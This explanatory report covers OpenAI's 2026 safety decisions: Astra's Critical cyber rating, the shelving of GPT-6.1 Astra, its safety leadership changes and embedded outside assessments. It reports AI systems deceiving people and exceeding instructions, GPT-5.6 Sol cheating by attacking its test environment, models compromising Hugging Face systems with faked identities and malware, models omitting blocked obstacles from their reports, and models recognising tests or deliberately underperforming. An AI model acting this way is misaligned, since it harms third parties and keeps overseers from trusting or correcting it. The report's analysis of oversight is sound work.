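In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk, according to a Bloomberg item by Coulton (2025). In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High in this category. Later that year, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for both biology and cybersecurity. The two stronger ones, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits, but they could not carry out a complete attack on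 their own in OpenAI's tests, so the company placed them below Critical.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

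On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while researchers did smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. The pause followed an incident in which OpenAI models compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that did not involve Astra. The framework was therefore not the only reason for the pause, although it did require stronger protection once Astra might be Critical. The large run, intended for future versions of Astra, restarted on 28 August.

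OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate expert-led tests, it produced working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system.

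The company nevertheless concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also relied on filters, account enforcement and limits on access, which made the remaining 8.5% less serious. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also sells those abilities, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical.

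The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it set stricter requirements and stopped the work on Astra that did not meet them, but continued other work on the model. This complied with the framework if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. The framework describes safeguards only for High, so outsiders had no published standard to check them against.

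### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, while alignment tests measure what it tends to do. A weak model can be deceptive even if a much more capable one behaves well. The two kinds of test led to different outcomes for successive versions of Astra.

GPT-6 Astra had dangerous abilities but did well on alignment tests. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

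On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of Safety Systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had exceeded its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Greater autonomy would have made these faults more serious, because people have fewer chances to notice when a model working alone exceeds its instructions.

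The decision shows that OpenAI will cancel a launch over alignment results, even weeks before the date. The cancellation applied to only one version, and OpenAI quickly followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI evidently does not require a model to be free of such faults before release.

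### How much the tests can show

OpenAI often designates a model High without proof that it is dangerous, because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. This was the case with ChatGPT agent and, for the first few weeks, with Astra. The practice makes sense because a needless safeguard usually does less harm than a missed danger. The final Astra designation had much stronger support, since the model had broken into well-defended software.

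Time is another constraint. In 2025, OpenAI cited the faster pace of releases as its reason for using more automated tests. In autumn 2026 it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the related Sol and Luna models on 22 September, planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in November. Slow studies with human participants are hard to fit into this schedule. Automated tests also become less useful as models improve, because once a model scores 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test cannot show how far beyond the threshold it is.

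The hardest problem is that models can recognise a test. A release will seem safer than it is if the model hides an ability or behaves well only under observation. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reported that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to, though this does not show that it does so unprompted. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, according to its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

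For this reason, a failed alignment test is stronger evidence than a passed one. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people even when it might have suspected a test, but GPT-6 Astra's perfect score could mean that it was well aligned, that it recognised the test, or some of both. In November OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations can check whether OpenAI interprets its results fairly, but a model that recognises OpenAI's tests may recognise theirs too.

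## Who has led the organisation, and how independent it is

Safety Systems has had three heads since 2023. The first two, Lilian Weng and Johannes Heidecke, have left OpenAI, and Saachi Jain has run the organisation on an interim basis since July 2026. That month OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research. The company argues that this gives safety staff a say earlier in a model's development, though critics argue that it makes them less able to delay a launch.

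### The succession

| Post | Holder | Period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | 2023 to 15 November 2024 | Co-founded a start-up |
| Head of Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | Late 2024 to July 2026 | Left OpenAI |
| Head of Safety Systems | Saachi Jain (interim) | Since July 2026 | In post |
| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to a research project at OpenAI |
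| Head of Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to spring 2025 | Moved to lead recruiting at OpenAI |
| Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 | Now works on self-improving AI |
| Head of model policy | Andrea Vallone | Until the end of 2025 | Left OpenAI |

Weng became vice-president of research and safety in August 2024 and left three months later. She went on to co-found Thinking Machines Lab with other OpenAI researchers, which was her reason for leaving according to Zeff, who first reported Heidecke's departure in Wired in July 2026. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. He told staff he was leaving after a reorganisation of the safety teams. Zeff's article links his departure to the reorganisation but doesn't quote him giving a reason.

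OpenAI made Jain, who had already led safety teams there, interim head while it looked for a permanent one. In August a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" rather than interim head, but this may have been only shorthand, since OpenAI had not announced a permanent appointment by early December.

Preparedness has changed leaders more often. Quiñonero Candela's move to recruiting left the programme without a dedicated permanent head, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and the gap lasted until OpenAI hired Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic. The assessments continued during the gap, and OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in that period, to ChatGPT agent.

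Vallone left model policy about two months after OpenAI reported on its mental-health work. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at the company, left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which gave no reason.

According to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Heidecke was the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. A total that high probably includes people from other teams, such as Mission Alignment. OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026 and had disbanded Superalignment in 2024. But turnover is high even within Safety Systems, which lost both of its permanent heads and the leader of model policy in 20 months.

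### The reorganisation of July 2026

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who had until then been vice-president of research and head of alignment. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, so the head of Safety Systems is now two levels below him.

Weng already held Glaese's title in 2024, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* described Glaese's role as "newly created". Weng ran Safety Systems herself, whereas Glaese came from alignment and supervises it through Jain. One executive therefore oversees both long-term alignment research and the safety of the next release, work that OpenAI had assigned to separate groups in 2023.

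Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. The memo, which Zeff saw, described "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, Chen added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web repeated the claim in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and on 18 August it added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times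 did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, the work continues and senior staff divide it by subject, but the accounts differ on whether those staff still form a team. OpenAI was still recruiting for Preparedness within Safety Systems in October, which gives the company's account some support, but a name in a job advertisement does not show that anyone coordinates the work. Scandinaro, who had run the whole programme, now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. In its statement, OpenAI mentioned no head of Preparedness between the subject leaders and Jain.

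If Preparedness has no head, Jain has to combine its specialists' findings while also running every other team. This matters most for dangers that span more than one specialism. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's models coordinated for months, faked identities and planted malware. A specialist in cyber risk would recognise the techniques, but the models were also acting outside their instructions, which is an alignment question. The head of Preparedness is also one of the people who may propose changes to the rules under the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI's statement left open who now holds that post.

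The Next Web also gave the case for dividing the work, which is that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can get a problem fixed. About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it restricted work on the model. The change had evidently not stopped the company from reaching an inconvenient finding. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new arrangement contributed to it.

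### Whether integration weakens safety

Critics of the July reorganisation argue that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. The argument depends on the incentives of research executives, who are responsible for producing better models and may see a safety objection delay one. Separate heads of safety and research have to take a serious disagreement to the company's leadership, which hears both sides, but a single executive in charge of both can settle it privately, and the leadership may never learn of it.

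Chen's argument concerns a different kind of failure, in which safety staff become involved too late. This had happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI's researchers on emotional reliance had no part in the release process. More independence would not have helped them, because nobody had asked for their findings. But the same episode also supports the critics, because OpenAI overrode its expert testers' doubts, and involving people early is of limited use if the company can set aside their objections.

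Events since July modestly support Chen's side. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week that Heidecke's departure became public, so it must have developed the model largely under the old structure. It released the model even though, by its own account, GPT-5.6 showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Under the new structure, OpenAI paused some training in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so a safety organisation inside research can evidently be part of a decision to stop a launch.

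Other explanations for this caution are at least as good. The Hugging Face attack had caused public alarm by September, which would have given the company reason to be more careful under any structure. It is also not known whether Glaese or Chen resisted either decision. The critics worry about cases where research leaders want to launch and safety staff do not. No such case has become public since the reorganisation, but none would if the critics are right that these disputes are settled privately.

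The head of Safety Systems never had a veto, so the reorganisation did not take one away. The post depends on influence, and an interim head usually has less. Executives whose models Jain might delay may also have a say in who gets the permanent job. But Jain publicly explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on the company's behalf, which suggests that the post still has some influence.

### Criticism from staff

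The repeated reorganisations had frustrated employees, according to The Next Web's summary of a Financial Times report. In August, according to Axios, Wired described a messy reorganisation of the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models. That description may apply to the separate Alignment department as much as to Safety Systems.

David Robinson made the most detailed public criticism. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an Atlantic essay published on 3 October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He argued that failures are inevitable under that approach and become more dangerous as models become more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people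 who try to make good choices, and did not blame individuals.

Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches, argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face attack and asked readers to imagine autonomous agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where overlapping safeguards keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also called for a new science of controlling autonomous systems and thought new laws alone would not be enough.

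OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared and had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. These steps show that the company will act on particular dangers, but Robinson had complained about its pace, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following month.

Robinson and Chen largely agree on the facts, and both describe a company that releases models at ever shorter intervals. Chen wants to coordinate safety and research more closely so that safety work can keep up, while Robinson wants more caution and more layers of protection. These remedies are compatible only if some of the layers lie outside the research organisation, because otherwise one executive's misjudgement could weaken several of them at once.

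### The embedded assessments

OpenAI began to arrange an outside check of this kind in the autumn. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November OpenAI announced the first four assessors.

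| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests may have missed | Samples of saved versions of the model, its outputs in training and tests, and monitoring records |
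| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, in order to monitor and correct training | Interpretability researchers who work mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR has tested OpenAI's monitoring systems once and has a preliminary agreement to do so again.

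The terms give the assessors some independence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the group takes no payment and has editorial control over its report. Transluce may ask for more access during the work. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Disputes can go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

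OpenAI may also ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe these conditions publicly an "essential part" of the agreement.

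NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

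OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. This loosens the restriction on conversations, but an employee with a complaint about management still could not raise it without management knowing.

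The critics are right on the central factual point, since Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment and appeared to be retreating from it. He still welcomed the programme, because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He was less sure about Goodfire, whose role seemed to him much like contract work. Its findings will go first to OpenAI's researchers, so it is less of an independent check than the other three.

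The most important restriction on Transluce is that it may publish results only about released models, although it will also examine at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The public could therefore remain unaware of a serious fault in a model that OpenAI's staff already use. The Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted report. The committee is part of the board and does not answer to Chen or Glaese, so it will have evidence about OpenAI's alignment tests that has not passed through the research executives. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.
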